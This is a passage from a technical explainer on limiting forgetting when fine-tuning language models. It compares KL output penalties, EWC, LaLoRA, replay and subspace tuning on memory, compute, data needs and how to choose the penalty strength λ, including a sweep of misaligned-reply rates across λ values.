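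It is harder to explain why a KL penalty on new examples worked so well for Riemer and colleagues and so badly for Chavan and colleagues. Riemer and colleagues trained small adapters on short examples, while Chavan and colleagues changed all the weights using long chains of reasoning. The second kind of training probably changes the model's outputs much more on inputs the penalty doesn't cover.

### Memory

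At two bytes per number, a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 GB. Each method has to store something on top of the model in training:

| Method | What it stores | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | Old weights | 14 GB |
| EWC | Old weights and one score per weight | 28 GB |
| Output penalty, full fine-tuning | A frozen copy of the model | 14 GB |
| Output penalty, LoRA | Nothing, if the adapter can be switched off | 0 GB |

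With LoRA, the original weights are already in memory, so switching the adapter off restores the reference model. EWC with a separate penalty for each of ten earlier tasks would need 280 GB, while online EWC stays at 28 GB. Benjamin and colleagues had already shown with a small network that EWC can take more storage than a set of old examples.

Storing the reference's outputs in advance would remove the need for the frozen copy, but full output distributions are large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each position takes 100 kB, so a million tokens take 100 GB.

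Even without a penalty, full fine-tuning of a model with three billion weights needs 48 GB of memory, not counting activations, according to *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). At the same rate, a model with seven billion weights needs 112 GB, and EWC adds a quarter to that.

The method LaLoRA computes EWC-style scores only for the adapter. The adapter for Llama 3.2 3B has about 4.6 million weights, and the penalty took up 40 MB, which is close to the size of two four-byte numbers per weight.

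The weakness of the saving is that a score measured at the start can be wrong later, as in the two-weight network. About 60% of the adapter's weights received a score of exactly zero, and these are probably the weights of the matrix A. LoRA starts with B at zero, so changing A alone has no effect on the output and its gradient is zero. Once training has moved B, changes to A do affect the output, but the penalty still doesn't limit them because the scores remain zero.

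### Computation

An output penalty on the new examples requires one more forward pass, the calculation that turns inputs into outputs, because the reference has to process each example too. Riemer and colleagues estimate that training with the penalty takes 1.5 times the computation of ordinary full fine-tuning, assuming that the backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes as much computation as the forward pass. A more common estimate is that the backward pass takes twice as much, in which case the penalty increases the total by a third, from the equivalent of three forward passes to four.

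They also argue that with LoRA the backward pass needs almost no resources and both models can run with little extra computation, and Kaczér and colleagues call the penalty's overhead negligible. These claims are right for memory but doubtful for time, because the gradient still has to pass back through the whole network to reach the early adapters. The two forward passes also can't share computation beyond the first adapter, because the later layers receive different inputs.

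Timings by Sliwa and colleagues support this. In their LoRA training, a forward pass took 0.309 seconds, a backward pass 0.439 and the weight update 0.058. A second forward pass of the same length would make each step about 38% longer. The LaLoRA penalty took 0.006 seconds, less than 1% of the step. Computing the scores at the start took under a second per dataset.

Comparing the models on separate inputs need not take more compute than comparing them on the task's own data. By default, Marek and colleagues used a comparison batch a quarter the size of the task batch. If a forward pass on the task batch takes one unit of compute and a backward pass takes two, the comparison batch adds 0.75 units for the new model's forward and backward passes and 0.25 for the reference model's forward pass. That is one extra unit in total, the same as for a penalty on the task data.

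Replaying one full-length web text per training example doubles the computation, and replaying three quadruples it. Adding selected safe data increases each run's computation by 5%. The developer also has to score the candidates, which Kaczér and colleagues estimate takes 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for a hundred fine-tuning runs.

Replay can also shorten training. Marek and colleagues found that a low learning rate reduces forgetting, but halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same loss. With replay, the model could train at a high learning rate and reach that loss much sooner with little forgetting.

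### Data that represents the old behaviour

A KL penalty on the new examples needs no old data, which is its main attraction for a company that receives a different dataset from every customer. But as the swapped operators show, it can also hinder learning from those examples. A penalty on broad text avoids that conflict, but the developer has to find or generate the text.

Generating text for replay can be difficult. Riemer and colleagues replayed text generated by the model itself, but it wasn't varied enough to help much. Self-generated text worked well for Marek and colleagues, so the sampling method probably matters.

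Importance scores can work with very little data. Sliwa and colleagues computed theirs from one batch of each of three public tests of common sense and science, and two or three batches protected old abilities about equally well. Scores from one test also reduced forgetting on the other two. But they also measured forgetting on the same three tests, so the experiment doesn't show how well a few batches protect abilities the tests don't cover. Sliwa and colleagues suggest that companies publish importance scores along with a model's weights, since only the companies have the original training data.

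Another approach uses only the weights to estimate what to protect. Chavan and colleagues' method, Subspace Tuning, breaks each weight matrix into directions ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. It then removes the part of every update that would read from or write to the top 99%. Averaged over four subjects, task accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 75.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. The average on older benchmarks was 81.0% before training. It fell to 79.6% with Subspace Tuning and to 37.6% with ordinary fine-tuning.

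The projection made each step take 1.5% longer. Recomputing the directions every ten steps raised the overhead to 37.6%, or 4.7% when eight processors shared the work. The method can also restrict the model too much for it to learn. On science questions, Qwen2.5-7B could not fit the task until Chavan and colleagues lowered the protected share to 90%.

### Choosing λ

With penalty strength λ, at the minimum of the total L_new + λD, reducing the drift D a little further raises the task loss by about λ times the reduction. In the earlier example with one weight, λ = 1 gives a weight of 2, where the task loss and the drift are both 1. Moving the weight to 1.99 raises the loss by 0.0201 and lowers the drift by 0.0199.

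Developers care about abilities, not drift itself, so they have to measure the trade-off. They train the model at several values of λ, usually spaced by factors of three or ten, and plot what it learned against what it kept. Kaczér and colleagues' sweep of the KL penalty shows how to read such a curve. "General" is the percentage of misaligned replies to general questions, and "task" is the same percentage for questions on the training subject.

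| λ | Code, general | Code, task | Medical, general | Medical, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 51.6 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 52.5 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 50.2 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 25.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The developer can first discard any setting that another one beats on both measures. On both datasets, this rules out training with no penalty, because λ = 0.01 gave less general misalignment and slightly more learning. For code, raising λ from 0.03 to 0.1 halved the learning and removed almost no further misalignment, so 0.03 is the natural choice.

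The medical curve has no such point. The same increase reduced general misalignment by 8.7 points and learning by 16.7 points. A developer who can accept at most 2% general misalignment would choose 0.1 and then try values between 0.03 and 0.1. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

A penalty strength λ that suits one method rarely suits another. Sliwa and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 1,000,000 because most of their importance scores were tiny. They chose one setting to retain as much as possible and another to favour learning, and chose two settings in the same way for a plain distance penalty on the adapter's weights.

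| Penalty and priority | Old tests (%) | School mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| LaLoRA, learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Plain distance, retention | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| Plain distance, learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |

When the developer prioritized learning, the two penalties performed almost equally well. Importance scores helped only when the developer wanted to retain as much as possible. In that case, plain distance retained slightly more but scored over six points lower on learning. A comparison at one λ per method could therefore have found either that importance scores help or that they make little difference. On a harder mathematics dataset, importance scores had no clear advantage even for retention, because plain distance at a strength of 0.1 matched LaLoRA's best retention and learned about as much.

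The tests used to choose λ should include old abilities that were not used to build the penalty. The developer also needs separate tests for the final result, because the best score among many runs is partly due to luck. The best setting can improve both the old abilities and the new task. Compared with training Llama 3.1 8B without a penalty, a LaLoRA strength of 5,000 raised accuracy on the old tests from 61.6% to 70.6% and on school mathematics from 34.9% to 40.9%.
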